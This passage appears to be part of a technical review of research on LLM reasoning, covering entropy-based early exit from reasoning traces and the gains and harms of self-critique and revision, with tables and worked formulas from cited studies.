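The two-model method performs nearly as well as training on correct answers, and its accuracy kept improving as the training set grew from 8,000 to about a million examples. This is better evidence against collapse than a short run. The judge's poor result shows that a checking step does not guarantee a useful reward. Verification worked in Countdown, where checking was easy, but using a judge to score these mathematics solutions left the model worse than before.

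The remedy reduces the bias but does not remove it. On questions where the pooled majority was wrong, selecting responses lowered the average reward error from 65.5% to 50.5%. Two models can also share a misconception, and pooling their answers does not reveal it. The trained model was right much more often than the untrained model on a single attempt, but it was slightly less likely to find a right answer in eight attempts. Training on correct answers was the only method in the comparison that improved both measures.

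## Using entropy to decide when to stop thinking

Early exit ends a reasoning trace once the model seems certain enough. This saves tokens whenever the model would have kept writing after settling on an answer. It raises accuracy only when it stops the model at a correct answer that the model would later have abandoned, which seems to be rare in mathematics.

### The early-exit procedure

Most early-exit systems let the model write until it reaches a step boundary, such as a blank line or the word "Wait". They then copy the unfinished trace, add a prompt for the answer, and have the model write a trial answer. If the trial answer passes a test, the system ends the trace and returns an answer. Otherwise the model continues the original trace to the next boundary. Simpler systems skip the trial answer and measure token entropy in the trace itself.

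*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes DEER, which stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough in a trial answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, calculate this confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is the cube root of their product, about 0.956, which is just above DEER's threshold of 0.95. Other systems stop when several trial answers in a row agree, regardless of confidence.

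Trial answers use tokens too. In *SABER* (2026), they made up an average of 3.8% of the tokens that three models generated. A system that keeps asking for trial answers but rarely stops early can use far more. When Min and colleagues tested DEER on GPQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, it used about four times as many tokens as letting the model finish.

### Two entropy rules

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) let a model work on each question in up to four steps of up to 8,192 tokens each. After the first step, their system averages the token entropy, computed from the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the average is at or below a threshold, the system returns the answer from that step. If not, the model continues through the other three steps. The threshold is the average entropy of correct answers in a small calibration set, which needs only five to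 ten examples.

This rule only determines whether a finished attempt needs more work, so it cannot interrupt runaway reasoning within the first 8,192 tokens. The table gives the average entropy of right and wrong answers after the first step, along with the savings that Sharma and Chopra report.

| Model and benchmark | Right answers, bits | Wrong answers, bits | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|---|
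| Qwen3-30B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, GPQA | 0.40 | 0.56 | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, AIME 2024 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, GPQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20B, AIME 2024 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, GPQA | 0.86 | 1.03 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, GPQA | 0.24 | 0.26 | – |

Sharma and Chopra report savings of 25% to 50% with no loss of accuracy, but the savings seem to count questions instead of tokens. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, and every AIME figure is an exact number of thirtieths (36.7% is 11 problems). The accuracy figures for the stopped questions fit the same counts (the 91% for gpt-oss-20B on AIME 2024 is 10 out of 11). If all four steps are equally long, stopping after the first saves three-quarters of a question's tokens, so the token savings would be about 20% to 38%.

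The accuracy claim is also weak. According to Sharma and Chopra's evaluation protocol, they scored the stopped questions on the answers the model gave after all four steps. This shows that low entropy predicts a correct final answer, but the model may not have had that answer when the rule would have stopped it.

Entropy gave the rule no usable signal in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, because the model's right and wrong answers had almost the same entropy. Instruction tuning alone does not explain this, because the Qwen3 model is also instruction-tuned and its entropy was informative. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but one Llama model on one benchmark is not enough to establish that.

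In *Think or Not?*, Yong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty over possible answers instead of over the next token. Their method, Adaptive Think, stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough. With QwQ-32B, it used 50.8% fewer tokens across six benchmarks, and average accuracy rose by 1.1%. They also found that later reasoning adds less and less information, especially in traces that end in a wrong answer.

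Adaptive Think needs the model's next-token probabilities, so the researchers ran it only on open models. For closed models such as OpenAI's o1, they could estimate uncertainty by sampling repeatedly, which let them analyse the reasoning but not stop it. *Think or Not?* leaves open-ended questions to future work.

### When falling entropy tracks correctness

Both rules assume that a model becomes more likely to be right as it becomes more certain. Suppose that, partway through a trace, a model would give the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. The entropy over these answers is 1.52 bits. If the next step moves the probabilities to 10%, 85% and 5%, entropy falls to 0.75 bits, just as it would if the right answer had the 85% and the first wrong answer had the 10%.

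Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, formulate the condition that entropy rules need. For each step that lowers answer entropy, they consider

log(p after the step / p before the step)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The assumption holds if the average of this quantity is positive. Some steps can still make the model more certain of a wrong answer, as long as they are outweighed by steps in the other direction.

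Pretraining does not guarantee that low entropy goes with correct answers, because it rewards predictable text whether or not the text leads to a right answer. Training on correct solutions can create this link. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. At first, lower entropy tended to go with a lower probability of the right answer, but the relationship reversed as training progressed.

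Checking the assumption at every step would take too much computation, so the researchers measured a correlation instead. They paused each trace at regular intervals, sampled 16 continuations, and compared the entropy of the resulting answers with −log p. A positive correlation means certainty and correctness tend to rise together. The table gives the average correlation for some of the 16 models.

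| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction-tuned models usually had stronger correlations than their base versions. On the harder MATH problems, the correlation weakened or turned negative in many of the smaller models. A strongly negative correlation is the worst case for early exit, because the model is most certain when it is least likely to be right.

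The reasoning model's result on MATH may come partly from the experiment's limit of 600 tokens per trace. Models of this type often write several thousand tokens on such problems. The researchers assigned the same placeholder answer to every output without a readable answer. If more and more continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, entropy would fall because they would all receive that placeholder.

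These correlations also do not show that a fixed threshold will work. They come from different points in one trace, while a threshold is applied to traces from different questions. A model could become more accurate whenever its entropy falls and still finish its right and wrong answers at the same entropy, as Llama 3.3 70B did.

### How much reasoning comes too late to help

Min and colleagues estimated how many tokens early stopping could save by asking for a trial answer after every step of completed traces. Across five open models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. A stopping rule could not safely save all of these tokens, because the match can only be identified once the trace is complete. The model may find the answer by luck, abandon it and return to it later. The percentages also include traces that ended in a wrong answer.

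*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces OTBench, which measures accuracy at many possible stopping points. Guan, Li and colleagues took 92,448 traces from six open models, cut each one about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. They define the best stopping point as the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at that point.

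| Benchmark | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Tokens after the best point | Drop from the best point, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.03 |

Guan and colleagues probably overestimate the accuracy drop, because they measured it from the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving the right answer at every point in a trace. With 16 answers per cut, chance alone would give the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A typical GPQA trace has about 22 cuts, and the highest of 22 measurements would average about 73%. The trace would seem to lose about 23 points even though its true accuracy never changed.

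This inflation is greatest when the chance of a right answer is near 50%, and it disappears when the model always gives the same answer. It may therefore explain part of the difference between GPQA and MATH500, where the models were almost always right.

The researchers tested the effect by repeating the calculation with fewer answers per cut. The drop was 11.07 points with four answers, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with all sixteen. Because the drop was still shrinking at sixteen answers, its true size is probably less than 9 points, but this check doesn't show by how much. The share of tokens after the best point also fell, from 74.7% with four answers to 64.3% with sixteen. Using fewer traces per question left both averages unchanged. The published 95% interval for the drop, 8.36 to 9.72 points, was calculated as if the measured accuracies were exact, so it doesn't account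 for error in them. The researchers could avoid the inflation by choosing the best point with half the answers and measuring its accuracy with the other half.

### The answer now and the answer later

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define a model's commitment as the chance that it would be right if it stopped now, and its verdict as the chance that it will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if continued, but the first would be right 75% of the time if stopped now and the second 25%. Stopping now would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first trace and lower it by 25 on the second.

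Many monitors predict only whether the final answer will be correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that even a perfect forecast of this kind cannot show whether further thinking would do harm. If a trace's chance of success were going to fall from 80% to 60% on average, a perfect forecast would already be 60%. The forecast therefore has no predictable trend, even when the model is about to abandon a correct answer.

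To measure how often that happens, the researchers took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had the right answer to a MATH500 problem and continued the trace four times from each point. The continuations lost the right answer 3.6% of the time on average, and all four kept it at 348 of the points. Most losses came from a few problems.

In another test, they edited 90 of these traces to include a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right in only 32.2% of cases when stopped straight after that sentence, but in 93.6% when it continued, almost as often as without the false correction. A rule that judged only the current answer could have stopped the model before it recovered.

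Accuracy often seems to fall as reasoning gets longer because easy problems finish first. If three of four unfinished traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separate this effect from real changes in the answers. The table gives changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH500.

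| Model | Accuracy of unfinished traces | Due to changed answers | Due to which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The traces that were still running improved in every case. When the researchers extended the 1.5B model's limit to 16,384 tokens, the estimated improvement was similar but too uncertain to rule out a decline.

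These results leave early exit little room to improve accuracy. On a held-out set of traces, a rule that used the answer key to stop each trace at its best point raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B model, while using 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules the researchers tried both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

Guan and colleagues' larger estimate is consistent with this. They found a drop of 1.83 points on MATH500, close to Zhou and colleagues' figures. Their average drop is larger mainly because of GPQA and LiveCodeBench, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

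### Fixed budgets and early exit

A fixed token budget is simpler than early exit, because someone sets a limit before the model starts. Guan and colleagues compared the best possible results from three approaches, using the answer key to make every decision:

| Decision | Share of full thinking needed to match its accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Think fully or not at all, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
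| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

Full thinking scored 72.3% on the same measure. More flexible methods must do at least as well here, because they can stop wherever a less flexible method would. Their lead depends on how much the best stopping point varies between attempts at the same question, and noise exaggerates that variation. The inflation described above affects early exit most, because each single-trace result uses only 16 answers, while each token-limit result pools 256 answers from 16 traces.

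Guan and colleagues tested one public method of each of the three kinds, and all of them did worse than these ideal versions. The comparison also did not count the computation needed for the stopping signal.

In practice, developers set a token limit without knowing the correct answers, and often use the same limit for every question. A limit low enough to stop needless checking on easy questions also cuts off the reasoning on hard ones. An early-exit system also avoids the empty replies that a low limit can cause, because it prompts the model for an answer when it stops the reasoning.

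Some models also have an effort setting. Anthropic offers higher effort levels for Claude Fable 5.2, and Sharma and Chopra ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models with reasoning effort set to high. A user chooses this setting in advance, so it does not depend on whether a trace has already reached an answer.

### Confident or stable answers that are wrong

Models are often confident in a wrong answer early in a trace. Min and colleagues checked the trial answer at the first point where each of two common rules would have stopped the model, across five models and five benchmarks. The answer was wrong 44% of the time when confidence first exceeded 0.95, and 64% of the time when three trial answers in a row first agreed.

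The model went on to reach the right answer in 42% of the wrong confident exits and 55% of the wrong stable ones. Stopping would have replaced an eventual right answer with a wrong one in about 19% of all confident exits and 35% of all stable exits. Both rates are much higher than the 3.6% chance of losing a right answer by continuing, though the models and benchmarks differ from those of Zhou and colleagues.

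Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. On OlympiadBench, confidence rules still made many errors at strict thresholds. On GPQA, errors became less common only when the rules stopped the reasoning so rarely that they saved few tokens. *SABER* likewise found that stricter thresholds raised accuracy and token use, although results changed little between 0.8 and 0.95.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) warns that entropy can dip briefly while the model is still uncertain, which triggers stopping rules that check one step at a time. Its alternative averages uncertainty over the intermediate answers and looks for a lasting change. This guarantees a limit on false alarms, but a model can still settle on a wrong answer.

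Hard problems may have no clear stopping point. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a separate predictor to decide when to stop. Its confidence rose sharply at the stopping point on MATH500 and a programming benchmark, but not on AIME 2025 or GPQA. On those harder tests, reasoning that continues after an answer first appears may usefully correct it.

Thresholds also fail to transfer between models. In Sharma and Chopra's AIME 2024 results, Qwen3's wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.45 bits, while gpt-oss-20B's right answers averaged 0.72. Nearly all of Qwen3's answers, including the wrong ones, would pass a threshold set for gpt-oss-20B. Sharma and Chopra therefore recommend calibrating the threshold separately for each combination of model and benchmark, which requires some questions with known answers.

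### Suppressing "Wait" instead of stopping

*CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model finish but discourages it from starting new checks. On OlympiadBench, a 7B reasoning model scored 56.4% with full reasoning and 46.0% when its trial answer was taken at the first agreement.

Their method, consistency-aware logit masking, also waits for several trial answers to agree. It then lowers the scores of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" so that the model is less likely to write them. The hard version bans these words. The soft version allows the first one and then adds a penalty to their scores,

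−10 × (1 − ρ^c)

where c is the number of these words since the agreement and ρ is between 0 and 1. As c grows, the penalty approaches −10, which makes each word about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others.

The table gives the 7B model's average accuracy and token use over five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.6% | 8,254 |
| Stop when trial answers agree | 36.1% | 1,432 |
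| DEER | 64.5% | 6,653 |
| Soft masking | 66.5% | 6,518 |
| Hard masking | 65.7% | 6,192 |

Masking saved about as many tokens as DEER and did not reduce accuracy. The gain over full reasoning is small, but once the trial answer is stable, using masking to discourage new checks works much better than ending the trace.

### Settled answers and loops

Masking does not force a trace to end, so a loop may continue without the suppressed words. Early exit can end a loop, but entropy is low both in a loop and when the model has settled on an answer, so a low-entropy rule alone cannot distinguish the two. Checking trial answers may not help either, since a model that repeats one mistaken argument may give the same trial answer each time. Stopping is sensible in both cases, but only the settled answer deserves much trust.

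Min and colleagues' system, PUMA, treats the two cases differently. A small model compares the meaning of each reasoning step with that of the previous one. When a step adds little, PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer, and it ends the reasoning only if that answer has high confidence and stays the same at the next repetitive step. If a trace has passed 50 steps and keeps repeating itself without meeting these conditions, a separate loop breaker can end it as long as at least one earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

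In the three models that the researchers analysed, about 70% of normal exits gave a right answer where full reasoning would also have been right. Among loop-breaker exits, 53% to 68% gave a wrong answer where full reasoning would also have been wrong. The loop breaker therefore mostly saved tokens on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

PUMA reduced token use by an average of 26.2% across five models. The 7B model's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, but only because of the two AIME contests, where the gain was about four problems out of 60. Its accuracy was unchanged on GPQA and slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. Removing the loop breaker reduced this model's token savings from 35.6% to 22.6%.

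## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

Unlike early exit, which cuts reasoning short, a self-critique pass adds more reasoning. It may catch a mistake, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The loop and its stopping rule

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model and three prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second shows the model that answer and asks for feedback that identifies a specific fault and suggests a fix, and the third asks for a revision based on the feedback. The model alternates between feedback and revision, with its earlier attempts still in the prompt, until it indicates that nothing needs changing or has completed four rounds. For example, a model that has written a program to add the numbers from 1 to N one at a time might criticise it as slow, then rewrite it with the formula N(N + 1)/2. Some later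 methods skip the feedback and ask directly for a better answer, an approach that the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) calls direct refinement.

A model that criticises and revises its own answer gets no outside information about whether that answer is right. The method worked well for tasks without a single right answer. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue responses that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In mathematics, none of the three main models gained more than 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

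*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a loop that uses outside feedback. An agent attempts a task and receives a signal from its environment, such as a score or a report of success or failure. The model uses this signal to write notes about what went wrong, then reads them before its next attempt. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points on a set of decision-making tasks, by 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by up to 11% on Python programming.

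### Gains that depended on the answer key

The first widely cited negative result came from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They pointed out that Reflexion and a similar method had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so only wrong answers went back for another round. Huang and colleagues reproduced this procedure with up to two rounds, then ran the loop without the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

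| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with answer key | One round without key | Two rounds without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

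The model revises only the answers that the answer key shows to be wrong, so it never loses a right answer and gets another try at every wrong one. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would find the right one within two rounds half the time. Guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

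When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without the answer key, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by about half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant, so asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to switch to one of them. The GPT-4 results are less certain because they come from only 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 for HotpotQA.

Weak initial prompts also inflated some gains. One Self-Refine task required the model to write text using a long list of concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the initial prompt. When Huang and colleagues put better instructions in the initial prompt, the first answer scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

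A critique also uses model calls that could instead produce independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues tested a debate method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses per GSM8K problem, debate scored 83.0% and majority voting scored 88.2%.

### Recovery, harm and the break-even point

A change in accuracy does not show how many answers a revision fixed and how many it broke. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two:

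change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose these rates are 30% and 2%. A model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right would fix 150 answers and break 10, gaining 14 percentage points. A model that gets 950 right would fix 15 and break 19, losing 0.4 points.

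Zhang's results include a case very close to this example. Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially solved 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) but made 31 of its correct answers wrong (2.5%), for a net loss of four correct answers.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same identity to calculate the break-even point. Revision helps only if

recovery rate / harm rate > initial accuracy / (1 − initial accuracy)

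If 75% of a model's first answers are right, revision improves accuracy only when the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it fixes) is more than three times the harm rate (the share of right answers it breaks). At 95%, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate, so even a model that fixed every wrong answer would lose accuracy if it broke more than about 5.3% of the right ones.

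The identity also shows that Huang and colleagues' totals don't reveal how many answers the model fixed and how many it broke. GPT-4's GSM8K score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round of revision without the answer key. Since only nine answers were wrong initially, Reitich calculates that the model fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17. Its recovery rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

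### Where repeated passes level off

If both rates stay constant, repeated passes stop changing accuracy when the number of answers fixed equals the number broken. Setting the change to zero gives an accuracy of

recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

With rates of 30% and 2%, this is 0.30 / 0.32, or 93.75%. Each pass closes 32% of the remaining gap to that level, whether the model starts above or below it.

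| Initial accuracy | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 5 passes | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 87.4% | 93.75% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.75% |

A single pass leaves accuracy unchanged if it starts at the eventual level. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult benchmarks with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own response. The recovery rate was 40.8% and the harm rate was 7.5%, so the method would raise accuracy if it started below about 84% and lower it if it started above that.

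In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same curve and tested it with eight models and eight datasets. Using rates estimated from one round, they closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. Their prompt asked the question again, and the model saw only its latest answer. The assumption of constant rates is less safe in a loop like Self-Refine, where the model also sees its earlier attempts.

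Assuming constant rates also leaves out differences between questions. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of fixing half of its wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other half. The recovery rate is 30% on the first pass, after which most of the remaining errors are unfixable. Ignoring newly broken answers, the rate falls to 17% on the second pass and 8% on the third.

In experiments where models repeatedly repair their own programs, *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found that revisions after the first added almost no information.

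The rates can also change with the mix of questions and with what the model sees. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also saw material from another model. A harm rate therefore applies to the procedure and tasks it was measured on, and developers need to measure it again when either changes.

### Revision across 29 models

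Zhang measured revision in 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). For most of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, Zhang also trained a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. The last column counts the combinations in which the gate beat both always revising and never revising.

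| Benchmark | Revision lowered accuracy | Gate beat both |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 19 of 25 |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 5 of 25 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, rising by 25.5 points from 17.4% to 43.0%. Revision fixed 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers but broke 44 of its 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. The starting score is suspiciously low, because Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the same instruction-tuned model at 85.7% on GSM8K before their training, about twice its revised score here. Zhang's initial prompt or answer extraction probably lowered the starting score, in which case much of the gain came from undoing that problem.

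The largest gain on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, also calls for caution. Three other models all scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, which suggests that they answered "no" to every question. That strategy would score well if most of the correct answers are "no". The revision prompt included an instruction to correct an answer that the premises did not justify, which may have pushed Qwen3-Coder towards "no" as well. Its accuracy could then have risen mainly because it answered "no" more often.

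*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the benefit depends on the task. Revision consistently helped when the model could check explicit constraints, go back over a complex line of reasoning or reconsider competing strategies in a word game.

### Prompts that reduce harm

Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping their first answers fixed. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while prompts that pressed the model to change its answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

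In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng use the same break-even rule and report a more successful prompt. Telling GPT-4o-mini to first verify its answer reduced its harm rate from 2% to 0% and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain. A 2% harm rate can cause a loss of at most 2 points in one pass, so the original loss must have built up over several passes. Eliminating the harm prevented the loss, but a larger gain would require a higher recovery rate.

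Across seven models and three benchmarks, Liu and Meng found that revision lowered accuracy whenever the harm rate was 0.5% or higher. The break-even rule does not support 0.5% as a universal limit, because the recovery rate needed to break even also depends on the model's initial accuracy. At a harm rate of 0.5%, a model with 70% accuracy needs a recovery rate of only about 1.2%, while a model with 95% accuracy needs 9.5%.

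### When a gate is worth using

Zhang's gates use information from the first answer, such as its token probabilities, entropy, length and format. They act before the revision is generated, so blocking a revision also saves the tokens it would have used. Training the gates requires questions with known answers.

The gates did best on BoolQ, where revision usually made answers worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the gate, an unusually large gain. In the 19 BoolQ combinations where the gate won, its median lead over the better of always revising and never revising was 0.9 points. Four of its five wins on GSM8K were by a single problem out of 1,319.

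A gate can also block useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder's gate on Corr2Cause left the score unchanged at 56.1%, while always revising raised it by 27.6 points. If revision nearly always helps or nearly always hurts, a fixed policy of always or never revising avoids this risk and needs no classifier.

Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions outside its training data. Only two of the 82 combinations have paired records that confirm the accuracy figures. One is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but 650 of its initial traces reached the 1,024-token reasoning limit, so the result does not show how the model revises finished reasoning. The experiments also exclude commercial models and harder recent benchmarks.

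### Gains from repaired formats

A grading program normally marks a response wrong if it cannot extract an answer from it. Suppose a model's first responses to 20 of 100 questions reach the length limit before giving an answer, and its second responses answer 15 of them correctly. Accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, although the model may not have changed any answer it had already given.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) split the total change after revision into changes between readable answers, gains from answers that became readable, and losses from answers that stopped being readable. In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting generally had a larger effect than changes between readable answers.

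Formatting problems can make revision seem to lower or raise accuracy. With the researchers' original prompts, revised answers often got cut off, and accuracy fell. After they improved the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, and revision seemed to raise accuracy. In both cases, changing one readable answer to another had little effect on accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also took reasoning that models had already written and forced the models to finish with a valid answer, such as a single letter for a multiple-choice question. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change between readable answers, which is good evidence that formatting caused much of the apparent effect. However, forcing an answer is a new request and might not recover the answer the model originally had in its reasoning.

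Among readable answers, accuracy barely changed for models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters changed their answers more often, and frequently for the worse. In five tests of two much larger models, total gains reached 27.5 points, but changes from one readable answer to another contributed nothing to them. Four of those tests had too many unreadable answers to meet the researchers' standard for inclusion, so they provide little evidence about how large models revise under good conditions.

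Format repair could affect many of Zhang's recovery and harm rates, because Zhang also counts unreadable answers as wrong. It cannot explain much of the Phi-4-reasoning-plus result, where only two initial answers and four revised ones were unreadable. It is a more plausible explanation for Devstral-2, whose BoolQ score fell from 91.4% to 30.5% after revision. That score is well below chance, so the model must have either produced many unreadable answers or systematically changed right answers to wrong ones.

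### Finding an error is harder than fixing it

To correct a mistake deliberately, a model has to find it and then fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these abilities separately. The models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told the model where the mistake was and had it go back to that point, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

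Self-Refine's gains on mathematics rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) finds that models have trouble locating mistakes even when they are given a correct solution to the problem.

Newer models also have difficulty identifying their own correct answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. A model that cannot reliably pick a correct answer from a set containing one is unlikely to identify when its first answer does not need revising.

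Models may also fail to correct an answer after being told it is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* describes an experiment in which five models were told whether each first answer was right, but not what the correct answer was. All five did better than with ordinary self-reflection, by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o, but how often they fixed their wrong answers varied considerably. The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors by chance, on average.

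A model can also fix an error without recognising it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions to GSM8K problems but corrected 29% when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 identified 82% and corrected 27%. The models may have made many of these corrections by solving the problem again. The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

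Li also asked the models to locate their mistakes, then gave them their own guesses as hints. The correction rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. Li writes that hints hurt all three models tested, but in the published results DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 corrections out of 30 to 8. The declines do not contradict the findings of Tyen and colleagues, who gave models the true locations of the mistakes.

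### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to correct

Li's main claim is that stronger models make fewer errors but correct a smaller share of them. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems but corrected only 17% of its errors in a single pass, a lower rate than either weaker model. Li proposes that its remaining errors are "deeper". By the models' own classification, 77% of DeepSeek's errors came from misunderstanding the problem or faulty logic, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation mistakes.

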